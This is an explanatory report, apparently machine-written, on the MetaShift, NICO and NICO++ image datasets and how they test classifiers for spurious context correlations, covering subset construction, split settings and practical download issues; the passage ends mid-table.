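# MetaShift and NICO: image datasets that test classifiers on naturally occurring changes of context

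## What is a context shift, and why test for it with unaltered photographs?

MetaShift, NICO and NICO++ are collections of photographs for testing image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes such as cat, dog or truck. All three also sort the pictures of each class by context, which can be the surroundings, the accompanying objects, the weather, or the object's action or colour. A researcher can train a classifier on cats beside sinks and dogs on grass, test it on cats on snow and dogs in cars, and measure how much accuracy it loses. The loss matters because people often use a classifier on pictures unlike its training pictures. *MetaShift* (Liang and Zou, 2022) gives the example of a model trained mostly on pictures of indoor dogs and then used on its users' outdoor photographs.

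### Cats on sofas, dogs by benches

People photograph cats mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors. Liang and Zou built a small test around this habit. Their training pictures of cats all contain a sofa or a bed. In one version, the training pictures of dogs all contain a bench or a bike, while the test pictures show dogs with a shelf. Cat and dog are the classes here, and sofa, bed, bench, bike and shelf are contexts. The images of one class in one context form a subset, such as dog(shelf). A context shift is a change between training and test data in the contexts in which the classes appear, such as the move from benches and bikes to shelves.

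In these training pictures a sofa predicts a cat perfectly, although being on a sofa does not make an animal a cat. This is a spurious correlation, which Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, define as a feature that predicts the label in the training data without a causal link to it. Despite the name, the correlation between sofas and cats is real in the data, and probably in most people's photo albums too, so "cat" is a good guess for a blurred shape on a sofa. It becomes a problem when the pictures come from somewhere the correlation does not hold.

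A model that answers "cat" because it detects a sofa is using a shortcut, a spuriously correlated feature in place of the object. The term comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which gives the example of a network that recognises cows on grass but misses them on a beach. The paper also explains why the usual test cannot expose the problem. Developers normally shuffle their pictures and hold some back for testing, so the cats in the test pictures are on sofas too. A model that detects sofas then scores as well as one that recognises cats, and only pictures on which the two models disagree can distinguish them. Collecting more data in the same way does not help much, because the cats in the new pictures will also be on sofas.

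Nor does the training procedure prefer one rule to the other. Ordinary training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation or ERM, adjusts the model until its average error on the training pictures is as small as possible:

minimise (1/n) × [loss(picture 1) + … + loss(picture n)]

Training lowers the model's average loss, where each loss measures how wrong the model is on one picture. If every cat in the training pictures appears with a sofa or a bed and every dog with a bench or a bike, a model that recognizes only these objects can reach as low an average as one that recognizes the animals. What the model learns depends on which is easier, and backgrounds are often easier to learn than animals.

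Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) distinguish two main kinds of context shift in *WILDS*, a benchmark of shifts from real applications. They treat the data as a mixture of domains, here contexts, each with its own weight. In domain generalisation, no test context occurs in training. For example, a model trained on dogs with benches must recognise dogs with shelves. In subpopulation shift, every test context occurs in training, and only the weights change. A model might learn from many indoor cats and a few outdoor ones, then be tested on equal numbers of both. There are also mixed cases, such as a test context that appears only a handful of times in training.

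Liang and Zou's second cat-and-dog test is a subpopulation shift. They trained on 1,700 pictures, of which 88% were indoor cats and outdoor dogs and 12% were outdoor cats and indoor dogs. A classifier that ignored the animal and labeled every indoor picture "cat" and every outdoor picture "dog" would be right on 88% of held-back pictures with the same mixture. On a test set with equal numbers of all four groups, it would be right half the time, and it would mislabel every outdoor cat and indoor dog.

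The average doesn't show that last figure, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, form one group for every pairing of class and context and report the lowest accuracy among them. By this measure, the network that Liang and Zou trained in the ordinary way did far better than the imaginary one. With 12% exceptions in training, it scored 84.0% on average and 71.5% on its worst group. When they cut the exceptions to 1%, or about 17 pictures, the average fell to 75.9% and the worst group to 56.2%, not much above the 50% expected from guessing. The network had learned something about animals in both cases, but it seems to have relied more on the setting when exceptions were rarer.

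The shelf test is still in use. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, train on 611 images of cats with sofas or beds and 512 of dogs with benches or bikes, then test on 201 images of cats and 259 of dogs, all with shelves. For ordinary training, they report 73.9% accuracy on average and 61.3% on the worse of the two groups.

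### Pasting objects or sorting photographs

To get a picture of a dog in an unusual place, one can either cut a dog out of its photograph and paste it onto a chosen background, or search existing photographs for a dog that was really in such a place.

Pasting cut-out objects onto chosen backgrounds gives exact control over what changes between images. In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Li (2026) cut out 100 objects of each of eight kinds and pasted them at one fixed size over eight kinds of background. The same 100 cats appear over grass, snow and a concrete wall, so a difference in accuracy between two backgrounds cannot come from the cats. Averaged over 20 classifiers, accuracy on cats was 24 percentage points lower over grass than over plain grey, but only 2 points lower over the wall. Accuracy on dogs fell by no more than about 2 points on any background.

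This is roughly what we would expect from classifiers trained on photographs of cats mainly indoors. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because these classifiers choose among the thousand classes of ImageNet, a standard training collection with far more dog breeds than kinds of cat. Li counts any breed as a correct answer for a dog, which makes "dog" an easy class to get right. Still, found photographs could not provide this comparison, because nobody has photographed the same hundred cats in all eight places.

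Pasting objects into new scenes makes the pictures look wrong. Li scaled every object so that its longer side spans 134 of the picture's 224 pixels, which makes a train as big as a cat. Araya-Martinez, Mohan and Lambrecht (2026) paste car parts into generated factory scenes. In *Semantically-Guided Domain Randomization for Industrial Object Detection in Low-Image-Budget Regimes*, they list further faults of the method: light from the wrong direction, mismatched shadows, jumps in colour at the object's edge, and possibly errors of perspective.

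Networks react to such details. *Cut, Paste and Learn* (2017) reports that object detectors trained on crudely pasted pictures performed poorly because of the visible edges. Blending the edges in several ways raised average precision, a common score for detectors, by 8 points.

Li tested for this problem by pasting each object back onto its own surroundings. A harmless edit should not change a classifier's answers, so Li excluded any classifier whose number of correct answers on 800 such pictures changed by more than 8. Of the 20 classifiers under evaluation, 2 failed this check on the first set of photographs and 6 on the second. An object put back where it came from has the right light and perspective, so the check can detect damage from blending and resizing but not from a mismatched scene.

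The best-known test that pastes objects onto new backgrounds is Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues placed 95% of the training waterbirds on water backgrounds and 95% of the landbirds on land backgrounds. A model trained in the ordinary way was then 97.3% accurate on average but 60.0% accurate on the worst group. Koh and colleagues value such tests because they allow clean experiments, but warn that a model that handles an artificial shift may not handle a real one.

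Sorting photographs avoids the artefacts. A dog photographed beside a shelf has its own shadow, the light of the room, and a plausible size. But the researcher can't control what else changes with the context. Compared with a dog beside a cabinet, a dog on a surfboard is photographed from further away and in harsher light, is wet, and may well be a different kind of dog. If accuracy drops, any of these differences could be the reason.

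Unaltered photographs are also limited in number, whereas a tester who pastes objects onto new backgrounds can always make more images. Liang and Zou had 129 photographs for dog(shelf). With so few, chance alone can shift an accuracy near 50% by about 9 points either way, so small differences between two models on that subset mean little.

In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) asked multimodal language models, which accept pictures as well as text, whether a given object was present in a photograph. For each object, they ranked real photographs by how clearly they showed something that usually appears with it, such as the road around a fire hydrant, and compared results from the two ends of the ranking. A small version of Qwen3.5 from February 2026 recognised objects in 96.9% of cases with the usual companion and 86.4% without it. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, recognised them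 in 88.0% and 67.6% of cases.

These gaps are probably larger than the typical effect of a missing cue, because for each object Hosseini and colleagues kept the companion that produced the widest gap. They also did not control for the object's size or visibility, so it may be smaller or half hidden in the photographs without the companion. Even so, selection alone is unlikely to explain gaps of 10 and 20 points, which suggest that classifiers developed after 2019 still depend on context.

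Pasting objects onto new backgrounds can show that the background caused a classifier's error, but it produces pictures nobody would take. Testing on unaltered photographs sorted by context measures how often the classifier fails on realistic pictures, though it leaves the cause of the failures partly uncertain. This second test is more direct evidence of how the classifier will perform on its users' photographs, provided that the sorting is sound.

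### The three collections

Older collections for domain generalisation had few domains, and these were often styles of picture, such as cartoons and photographs. In *NICO++*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2022) count four domains in PACS and six in DomainNet, two widely used examples. With four domains, a researcher usually trains a model on three and tests it on the fourth, which gives little evidence of how it would do in a fifth.

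NICO was an early attempt to build a better test from ordinary photographs. He, Shen and Cui (2019), in *Towards Non-I.I.D. Image Classification*, collected it by searching for images with phrases that combine a class and a context. "Non-I.I.D." in their title means that training and test pictures do not come from the same distribution. NICO covers ten kinds of animal and nine kinds of vehicle, each in nine or ten contexts, such as dogs on grass, in cars or on beaches. MetaShift instead regroups photographs in which annotators had already listed the objects. NICO++ was also collected through image search, but on a larger scale, with ten contexts that all classes share and ten more specific to each class. Zhang and colleagues call these contexts "domains", but this report uses "context" throughout.

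| Collection | Classes | Subsets (one class in one context) | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICO | 19 | 188 | nearly 25,000 |
| MetaShift | 410 | 12,868 | about 200 per subset, from a source of 113,018 photographs |
| NICO++ | 80 | 1,600 | about 232,400 |

The subset counts of MetaShift and NICO++ are not quite comparable. In NICO++ each picture has one class label and one context label. In MetaShift a photograph of a dog catching a frisbee on a lawn belongs to both dog(frisbee) and dog(grass), and it can also belong to subsets of other classes. Multiplying the number of subsets by their average size gives about 2.6 million entries for at most 113,018 photographs, so the average photograph appears in more than twenty subsets. MetaShift therefore has by far the most contexts but fewer distinct pictures than NICO++, and anyone who builds a test from it must first remove the training pictures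 that also occur in the test set.

Real photographs do not guarantee a realistic test. The pictures in the cat-and-dog experiments are all genuine, but Liang and Zou decided that one training set would contain no dogs on sofas and that another would contain exactly 12% or 1% exceptions. NICO's makers collected its pictures by typing phrases into a search engine. The correlations in these datasets may therefore come from the way people chose and sorted the pictures, and may differ from those a classifier would meet in use.

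Context shifts also vary in size. A shelf seems closer to a cabinet than to a surfboard, and all three collections come with proposed measures of this distance. These measures can help predict where a classifier will fail only if accuracy falls as the distance between contexts grows.

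## How does MetaShift choose contexts from scene annotations?

Liang and Zou made MetaShift by sorting the images in Visual Genome, an existing collection in which paid workers had already listed the objects in each picture. They took no new photographs and hired no one to label any. The contexts in MetaShift therefore depend on what those workers mentioned and on how other researchers later cleaned up their wording.

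### The annotations behind MetaShift

Krishna, Zhu and colleagues built Visual Genome from 108,249 photographs (*Connecting Language and Vision Using Crowdsourced Dense Image Annotations*, 2016). All of them are also in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs from Flickr with labels for common objects. More than 33,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, annotated the photographs over six months. About 93% of the workers were in the United States.

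Krishna and colleagues wanted a scene graph for every photograph, a record of its objects, their attributes and the relations between them. They found that workers who wrote these graphs directly kept to easy, frequent relations, such as a man wearing a shirt, so they asked for descriptions first. One worker drew three boxes on a photograph and wrote a phrase about the contents of each. Later workers saw some of the earlier phrases and had to add new ones, until the photograph had 50 phrases. To keep phrases such as "sky is blue" from turning up everywhere, the software rejected any phrase that was too similar to an earlier one for the same photograph or to one of the 100 most common phrases in the whole collection.

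Workers then broke the phrases into parts. From "woman in shorts is standing behind the man", a worker would list the woman, the shorts and the man as objects and draw a tight box around each. A worker would then add that the woman is standing, in shorts and behind the man. Krishna and colleagues joined the parts from all the phrases into one graph, and merged heavily overlapping boxes only after workers confirmed that they showed the same object. They kept attributes and relations only if at least two out of three workers judged them correct, while objects went through a quicker check. The average photograph had 21 objects and 18 relations.

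An object appears in the graph only if a worker mentioned it. Fifty phrases cover much of a photograph, but MetaShift has no record of a shelf that nobody described, which limits how far its contexts can be trusted.

The workers also wrote in their own words, so one kind of object could have several names. Liang and Zou avoided much of this problem by starting from a cleaned version of the graphs. Hudson and Manning (2019) had prepared it for *GQA* because their program for generating millions of questions about photographs needed a consistent vocabulary. They corrected typing errors, merged synonyms and dropped rare or vague terms. They deleted relations that would sound odd in a question, such as a woman in a shirt, and used the positions of the boxes to add which objects were to the left or right of others. They also recorded a photograph's location or weather when the objects in it made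 these clear.

Hudson and Manning report a final vocabulary of 1,740 kinds of object. Liang and Zou count 1,702, as does *Graphhopper* (2021), a paper on answering questions about images. The released data therefore probably differ slightly from the vocabulary Hudson and Manning describe.

MetaShift may draw on about three quarters of the photographs counted in its published statistics. Liang and Zou give 113,018 as their starting point, which is the size of GQA as a whole. But Hudson and Manning held back the scene graphs for GQA's test portions, as *Understanding the Role of Scene Graphs in Visual Question Answering* (2021) explains, and the instructions in MetaShift's *Getting Started* use only the public graphs. *Fine-Grained is Too Coarse* (2023) puts the number of GQA images with scene graphs at 85,638.

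### From a scene graph to a subset

The company Hugging Face hosts datasets, and Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for MetaShift* gives the graph of one photograph in full. It shows a small cat on a dock. The graph has 13 objects, two of them walls:

| Object | Attributes | Relations |
|---|---|---|
| cat | small | perched on the dock; to the left of the ground |
| head | none | of the cat |
| tail | thick | of the cat |
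| ground | none | to the right of the cat |
| tire | black | to the left of the blue wall |
| wall | blue | to the right of the tire |
| wall | wood, green | none |
| floor | broken, wood | none |
| trailer, building, walkway, dock, paint | none | none |

For contexts based on objects, Liang and Zou use only the first column. They reduce the graph to a list of tags, where each tag means that the picture contains an object of that kind. This photograph has 12 different tags. Cat is the class, and the other 11 are possible contexts.

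The rule for forming subsets is short:

class(context) = all photographs that have both the class tag and the context tag

For each class, Liang and Zou form a candidate subset of its photographs for every tag in the vocabulary, then drop subsets with fewer than about 25 photographs. The photograph of the cat on the dock belongs to the candidate subsets cat(dock), cat(trailer), cat(wall) and eight others. Taken literally, the rule also yields cat(head) and cat(tail), which are hardly contexts, since nearly every cat has both. These subsets would mostly contain photographs in which a worker chose to tag that body part.

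The dataset card gives this photograph as an example from cat(ground). The box around the ground measures 30 by 23 pixels in a picture of 500 by 333, or about 0.4% of the area. The box around the dock covers about 70%, and the cat is sitting on the dock. MetaShift treats the two the same because its rule ignores an object's size and its relation to the animal.

A photograph belongs to cat(sink) if it shows both a cat and a sink. The cat may be in the sink or across the room from it, so anyone who reads "cat(sink)" as "cats in sinks" will misjudge which images the classifier was given.

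This looseness does limited harm when detecting shortcuts, since a classifier can use a sink as evidence of a cat wherever the sink is in the photograph. Using the relations would also have excluded many photographs. The average Visual Genome photograph has 21 objects, which form 210 pairs, but only 18 relations, so fewer than one pair in ten has a recorded relation. The left-and-right relations that Hudson and Manning added would fill many of the gaps, but they provide little information about context. Requiring "in" or "on" would probably have reduced most subsets to fewer than 25 photographs. A researcher who wants cats in sinks can use Hugging Face's loading program to get the full graph of each picture and filter by relation.

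Even under the loose rule, most combinations of class and context have too few images or none. The 410 classes and 1,853 contexts could form about 760,000 pairs, of which Liang and Zou kept 12,868 (1.7%), an average of 31.4 subsets per class. Of the 1,702 kinds of object, 1,292 appear only as contexts, possibly in part because they had too few subsets to become classes. The loading program by Hugging Face (2022), adapted from Liang and Zou's own script, discards any class with five subsets or fewer.

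A minimum of 25 photographs is also low for a test set, because chance alone can then shift an accuracy near 50% by about 20 points either way. Liang and Zou's tests of domain generalisation use subsets of 129 to 375 photographs, and other users of MetaShift would get more reliable estimates by avoiding the smallest subsets.

### Objects, settings and attributes

Objects account for 1,702 of the 1,853 contexts. Liang and Zou add 37 general settings and 114 attributes.

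The 37 settings are indoors and outdoors, seven kinds of weather, four rooms and 24 places, from beaches and forests to hotel rooms and parking lots. They are closer than single objects to what people usually mean by the context of a photograph. But they still depend on the objects, because Hudson and Manning inferred location and weather from the objects in the graph. They left both blank when the objects did not provide enough information. For example, the cat on the dock has no location or weather entry, even though a person could describe where it is in some detail.

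Attributes describe the object to be classified, including its colour, material, shape, pose or activity, as in cat(orange), bench(wooden), plate(square) and dog(jumping). A black cat against a white wall doesn't belong in cat(white), so these subsets must take into account which object each attribute describes, though they can ignore relations between objects. Attributes also extend the idea of context well beyond the background. A jumping dog has a different outline from a sleeping one, so a classifier may fail on jumping dogs because it never learned that outline, rather than because it relies on the background.

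The totals slightly overstate the variety. The 114 attributes listed in MetaShift's *Preview* include only 111 different words, because "leather" appears twice under material, and "dark" and "short" each appear under two headings. "Grass" is on the list of places, but Hudson and Manning also give it as an example of an object, so dog(grass) could be a subset of either kind.

### Merging subsets that are nearly the same

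Subsets with different names often have similar content. Most photographs that show a sink probably also show a faucet, so training a classifier on cat(sink) and testing it on cat(faucet) would involve hardly any shift. Some tags are also more general than others. For example, MetaShift has dog(vehicle) as well as dog(car) and dog(truck).

For their experiments on domain generalisation, Liang and Zou therefore merged similar subsets before choosing which to train and test on. They used the meta-graph, a network for each class in which every node is a subset and an edge connects two subsets that share enough photographs. Edges have larger weights when the overlap is larger. A community is a group of nodes with many heavy edges between them and few to other nodes, and Liang and Zou merged the subsets in each community into one.

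To find the communities they used the Louvain algorithm, which looks for a division of the network with high modularity. Modularity compares the weight of the edges inside the communities with the weight one would expect there by chance:

modularity = sum over all communities of [ inside / total − (attached / (2 × total))² ]

Here "total" is the weight of all edges in the network, and "inside" is the weight of the edges between members of the community. "Attached" adds up the weights of every member's edges, so it counts each inside edge twice. The squared term is the share of the weight that would fall inside the community if the edges connected nodes at random but each node kept the same combined edge weight.

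In an example with invented weights, four subsets of cat pictures are connected by three edges. The edges between sink and faucet and between sofa and blanket each weigh 0.8, and the edge between faucet and sofa weighs 0.2, for a total of 1.8. Modularity is highest, at 0.39, when the subsets form two communities, a bathroom pair (sink and faucet) and a living-room pair (sofa and blanket). Each pair contributes 0.8/1.8 − (1.8/3.6)². Modularity is 0 if all four subsets form a single community and −0.25 if each stands alone.

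Dozens of subsets can be divided in far too many ways to try them all, so the algorithm takes the best step available each time. It starts with every node in its own community and moves single nodes between communities wherever this raises the score. When no such move helps, it merges each community into one node and repeats the process on the smaller network, until the score stops rising. It may miss the best division. It also doesn't name the communities, so someone has to look at the pictures to see that one of them amounts to "bathroom".

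The published total of 12,868 subsets is the number before any merging, so a researcher who treats each subset as a separate context will find many near-copies.

### The same photograph in many subsets

If MetaShift draws only on the 85,638 photographs with public scene graphs, the average photograph belongs to about 30 subsets rather than 23.

The number is so high because a photograph contributes pairs of tags. If a photograph has k different object tags, and all of them are also classes, each object can be the class with any of the others as its context, which gives k × (k − 1) memberships. Six tags would give 30 memberships. The photograph of the cat on the dock has 12 tags and would have 132 memberships if every tag were a class and every pairing had 25 photographs.

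If a classifier is trained on dog(frisbee) and tested on dog(grass), some of the test images will also have been in the training set, so its measured accuracy will be too high. The problem is worst for the mildest shifts, because similar contexts share the most images. If it isn't corrected, accuracy could appear to fall as the distance between training and test contexts grows, even if the contexts had no effect on the classifier.

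Liang and Zou delete the shared photographs from the training set, which changes its composition as well as its size. If the test set is all of dog(grass), no photograph left in dog(frisbee) has the tag "grass". The remaining photographs will show dogs with frisbees on beaches, in snow, or on lawns that no worker tagged, so the shift is larger than the names of the two sets suggest.

A photograph can also have two class labels. Under the rule for forming subsets, bus(truck) and truck(bus) contain the same photographs, labeled "bus" in one and "truck" in the other. Liang and Zou's test of buses against trucks includes bus(traffic light) and truck(traffic light) in its training subsets, and a street scene with a traffic light and both vehicles would qualify for both. Unless the researcher removes such pictures, the classifier has to give the same image two different labels.

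Hugging Face's loading program for MetaShift returns one record for every pairing of a photograph and a context, so the same photograph can appear many times. It puts all the records into a single training set, which leaves users to make their own test set. The dataset card lists 86,808 records. Splitting them at random would put copies of the same photograph in both the training and test sets. Splitting by the photograph's identification number, which every record includes, avoids this.

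### The same recipe on COCO

The rule needs only photographs with several tags each, so it can be applied to datasets other than Visual Genome. Liang and Zou checked this on COCO, whose annotators had marked the objects in each picture using a short fixed list.

| | Visual Genome version | COCO version |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 410 | 80 |
| Subsets | 12,868 | 1,321 |
| Subsets per class | 31.4 | 16.5 |
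| Average photographs per subset | 200.4 | 389 |

The COCO version has fewer contexts and larger subsets, as expected from a short list of common objects. Its median subset has 124 photographs, less than a third of the average, so a minority of very large subsets pulls the average up.

COCO's labels cover only objects, not rooms, weather or attributes. To repeat their test with indoor and outdoor cats and dogs, Liang and Zou had to define the two settings by COCO's broader groups of objects. A picture counted as indoor if it contained furniture, an appliance, electronics, or something from the kitchen or indoor groups, and as outdoor if it contained a vehicle, sports equipment or something from the outdoor group. A dog next to a garden chair would count as indoor by this definition. They trained on 3,000 photographs and tested on 524.

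Ordinary training gave results similar to before. Accuracy on the worst group was 72.2% when the exceptions, outdoor cats and indoor dogs, made up 13% of the training set, and 45.2% when they made up 1%. The lower figure is worse than guessing and 11 points below the matching result on Visual Genome.

The COCO version shows that the method works with a different set of labels. It is weaker evidence that the method works on different photographs, because Visual Genome's images came from COCO and the two versions may well share many of them. Images from another source, such as medical or satellite images, would be a harder test.

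### What a user can download

MetaShift sorts other people's photographs into subsets. Stanford hosts the photographs and a 42.7 MB file of scene graphs on GQA's download page. Liang and Zou's GitHub repository for MetaShift contains the code and a file listing the ID numbers of the photographs in each subset.

According to MetaShift's instructions, this file lists 17,938 subsets, of which 13,543 have more than 25 usable photographs. The paper's figure is 12,868. The rule against classes with few subsets may explain part of the difference, or the file may have changed since the paper.

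By default, the script that generates MetaShift produces only eight classes: cat, dog, bus, truck, elephant, horse, bowl and cup. It makes a folder for each class, with a subfolder for each subset, such as dog(surfboard). To save storage, these subfolders contain links to the downloaded photographs instead of many copies of each one. The script also draws the meta-graph of each class.

The instructions for getting the full collection are to set the option ONLY_SELECTED_CLASSES to "True". This is probably a mistake for "False", since the name suggests that "True" would limit the output to selected classes. Users who follow the instructions should check how many classes they get.

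Separate scripts rebuild the cat-and-dog experiments. The domain generalisation script also produces test subsets beyond those in the paper, including cat(shelf), dog(sofa) and cat(computer). Results reported "on MetaShift" can therefore be based on different pictures in different papers. For example, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav tested on about twice as many pictures of dogs with shelves as Liang and Zou did.

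MetaShift is also available through Hugging Face, where the default is six classes, leaving out bowls and cups. Liang and Zou's dataset there is only 32 kB because it contains a description and a loading program, which downloads about 21.9 GB from Stanford and GitHub when run. Current versions of Hugging Face's datasets library no longer run such programs. Support ended with version 4.0.0, according to *Cannot load Conll2003*, a thread on the company's forum, so a user has to install version 3.6.0 or earlier, or work from the GitHub files.

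## How were the contexts in NICO and NICO++ chosen?

For NICO and NICO++, researchers first chose the contexts for each class, then searched the web for matching photographs. This let them look for unusual combinations, such as penguins in autumn, but people had to check the pictures by hand. Liang and Zou worked in the opposite order for MetaShift, starting with annotated photographs and taking the contexts from the annotations.

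### From photo tags to search queries

NICO has two broad groups of classes, animals and vehicles. When He and colleagues picked the classes from COCO's list of 272 candidates, they preferred ones that look very different from one another. They chose ten animals (bear, bird, cat, cow, dog, elephant, horse, monkey, rat and sheep) and nine vehicles (airplane, bicycle, boat, bus, car, helicopter, motorcycle, train and truck).

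They found contexts using YFCC100M, a collection of about 100 million Flickr photos and videos, many of them tagged by their uploaders. For each class they listed the tags that often appear with it, then dropped those that occur with only a few classes. They went through the remaining tags by hand and kept those that describe the object itself, such as its colour or what it is doing, or its background. This manual check was necessary because Flickr tags can also be names or dates, which would be useless as contexts.

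He and colleagues took only words from YFCC100M, not pictures. To find pictures, they combined each class with each of its contexts into a query, such as "dog on snow", and collected the top results from Google and Bing image search. They then checked by hand that each picture showed both the class and the context, and tried to keep the number of pictures similar across the contexts of a class. They did not require the object to be centered, which they say makes NICO's photographs more realistic than ImageNet's.

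Buses and trains have nine contexts each and every other class has ten, which gives 188 subsets. The class sizes add up to 24,214 pictures, or about 129 per subset. These are the contexts for dogs and boats:

| Dog | Images | Boat | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| on beach | 280 | yacht | 281 |
| eating | 264 | in river | 265 |
| on snow | 238 | sailboat | 252 |
| on grass | 158 | wooden | 248 |
| lying | 143 | at wharf | 219 |
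| in water | 139 | in sunset | 196 |
| in cage | 122 | in city | 194 |
| running | 101 | crossing a bridge | 190 |
| at home | 92 | on beach | 168 |
| in street | 87 | with people | 143 |
| **Total** | **1,624** | **Total** | **2,156** |

Six or seven of the dog contexts are places, and the others are actions. Three of the boat contexts are kinds of boat. If a classifier trained on wooden boats fails on yachts, it is probably because yachts look different, and the surroundings may matter little.

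The contexts also overlap. A dog can eat on grass, and a yacht can sail down a river at sunset. The context counts add up to the class totals, so each picture appears under only one context, even when it fits two. A researcher who trains on dog(eating) and tests on dog(on grass) may therefore have many training pictures that also show grass. He et al. seem to have known this, since they list "orthogonal contexts" among their plans for improving NICO.

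The collectors did not fully achieve the balance they wanted. The largest dog subset is more than three times the size of the smallest. For rats, four of the ten contexts (in a hole, lying, on snow and running) have exactly 50 pictures each, which looks like a minimum they set for combinations that were hard to find.

### Four ways to split the same pictures

The same photographs can make an easy or hard test, depending on how a researcher divides them into training and test sets. Yue He and colleagues describe four ways to divide them.

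In the minimum bias setting, the researcher ignores the contexts and splits the pictures at random. Of the 1,624 dogs, 1,300 might go into training and 324 into the test, and about 15% of the dogs in each set would be on snow. This is the usual test on held-back pictures, and it provides a baseline for the other three settings. He and colleagues used 8,000 training and 2,000 test pictures each for animals and vehicles.

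Under proportional bias, every context occurs in both training and test, but in different proportions. In the report's terms this is a subpopulation shift. He and colleagues let one context dominate and measure the imbalance by the dominant ratio:

dominant ratio = images in the dominant context / average number of images in each of the other contexts

For example, a training set with 250 dogs on beaches and 50 dogs in each of the other nine contexts has a dominant ratio of 5:1. The test set might contain 30 dogs from every context, a ratio of 1:1, or reverse the imbalance with 6 dogs on beaches and 30 in each other context, a ratio of 1:5.

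A ratio of 5:1 may sound as if five dogs in six are on a beach. In fact only 36% are, because the comparison is with the average of the other contexts and not with their sum. With k contexts and a dominant ratio of r, the dominant context's share is

share = r / (r + k − 1)

which gives 5/14 for r = 5 and k = 10. Liang and Zou's cat-and-dog test, in which 88% of the animals were in their usual setting, has a ratio of about 7:1 because there are only two settings. To reach 88% with ten contexts, the ratio would have to be 66:1. In their comparison of training methods, He and colleagues went no higher than 5:1, so a classifier still saw many dogs away from the beach.

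Compositional bias leaves some contexts out of training. For example, a classifier might be trained on dogs in seven contexts (at home, eating, in cages, in streets, lying, on grass and running), then tested on those seven plus water, beaches and snow. He et al. varied the number of training contexts from three to seven but kept the number of training pictures the same, so that fewer contexts did not also mean less data. Testing only on the three missing contexts makes this a test of domain generalisation. He et al. also combined this version with proportional bias by letting one of the seven training contexts dominate.

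Adversarial bias also takes the other classes into account. Suppose the task is to tell dogs from other animals. The training set contains cats, horses and sheep on snow but no dogs on snow, and the test set contains dogs on snow. Under compositional bias, dogs on snow would only be missing from the training set. Here the training pictures also link snow with the other animals, so a classifier that uses snow as a sign of "not a dog" will reject the dogs in the test set. He and colleagues call snow a confounding context, and they make the test harder by adding more such contexts.

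This setting explains why they dropped tags that occur with only a few classes. If dogs were the only animals pictured on snow, no training set could link snow to other animals instead. The shift, as measured by their Non-I.I.D. Index, tends to grow from the first setting to the fourth.

In all four settings, the developer of the classifier may or may not know the test mixture in advance. Yue He and colleagues consider the setting more realistic and harder when the developer doesn't know it.

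### Why NICO did not suit standard tests

Researchers who study domain generalisation usually hold out the same context for every class. They train on all classes in photographs and cartoons, for example, and test on all classes in sketches. This requires every class to occur in every context, which is not the case in NICO.

No context in NICO occurs with all 19 classes. Snow comes closest with 16, missing only birds, airplanes and boats. A researcher could drop these three classes, but would lose more with each added context. Only 12 classes have pictures on both snow and grass, and only seven have pictures on snow, on grass and on a beach: dogs, horses, monkeys, bicycles, helicopters, motorcycles and trucks.

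The researcher could instead hold out different contexts for different classes, as He and colleagues did. But then "accuracy on snow" has no clear meaning, because it covers different classes from "accuracy on grass". Training methods that compare contexts also have trouble. If the snow pictures include no birds, a method that looks for differences between snow and grass will find a difference in the animals as well as the ground.

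Zhang and colleagues, who include all three of NICO's makers, cite this lack of alignment as a reason for building a new dataset. They add that it rules out standard tests of domain adaptation, in which the developer has some information about the test context, typically unlabeled pictures from it.

### Ten shared contexts and ten for each class

NICO++ has 80 classes: 40 animals, 12 plants, 14 vehicles and 14 other objects, such as chairs and umbrellas. All of them share ten contexts:

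- water, grass, sand and rock
- autumn and winter
- indoor and outdoor
- dim and dark

Few specific scenes make sense for both a whale and an umbrella, so Zhang and colleagues made each shared context a family of similar scenes. "Water", for instance, includes swimming, being in a pool and being in a river. The drawback is that the same label can cover quite different surroundings. A dolphin in water is probably under the surface or leaping out of the sea, while a bicycle in water may be standing in a flooded street.

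The shared contexts in NICO++ overlap, as NICO's contexts do. Most pictures on grass, sand or rock are also outdoor pictures, yet each picture has only one context label. In one of Zhang and colleagues' three standard tests, classifiers are trained on "autumn", "rock", "dim" and "grass" and tested on "outdoor" and "water". The training pictures therefore already show many objects outdoors. The test is still useful because the training pictures differ from the test pictures in other ways, but good accuracy on "outdoor" does not show that a classifier trained indoors would work outside.

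Each class also has ten contexts of its own. Zhang and colleagues required these to differ from the shared ones and to include a balanced variety of actions, colours, backgrounds, camera angles and accompanying objects. The ten contexts for dogs are lying, pug, wearing clothes, running, with a dog chain, teddy dog, eating, on stairs, in a cave and sticking out the tongue.

As with NICO's boats, some of these contexts are subtypes. Dogs have a context for pugs, and cats have contexts for ragdolls and Maine cats. The contexts for bears even include wombats, which are marsupials, and teddy bears, which are toys. A classifier that has learned what bears look like should not call a wombat a bear, but its correct answer would be counted as an error. Such cases are a small part of NICO++, but they are a reason to read the list before using the class-specific contexts.

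### A million downloads

Zhang and colleagues collected most of NICO++ much as He and colleagues had collected NICO. They combined a class name with a phrase for the context, such as "dog sitting on grass", and entered each combination into several search engines. They used over 32,000 combinations, about 20 on average for each of the 1,600 subsets. By using several phrases per subset, they probably found more varied pictures than NICO's single query could.

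The searches returned over 1 million images, many of which did not match the query. Two annotators labeled the class and context of each image, and Zhang and colleagues kept only the images on which both agreed. This left 232,400 images, fewer than one in four.

Agreement between two annotators is a stronger check than any made on MetaShift's contexts, where a tag means only that a worker mentioned the object. Agreement still leaves some cases unsettled, because both annotators can accept "grass" for a picture that would fit "outdoor" equally well.

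The published counts for the subsets add up to about 219,000 images, about 14,000 short of the total. Zhang and colleagues do not explain the difference.

### Fifty penguins in autumn

Searching for pictures of every class in every context does not turn up equal numbers of them. These are the shared contexts for three of the classes:

| Context | Penguin | Dog | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 396 | 886 | 50 |
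| grass | 355 | 488 | 62 |
| sand | 258 | 410 | 50 |
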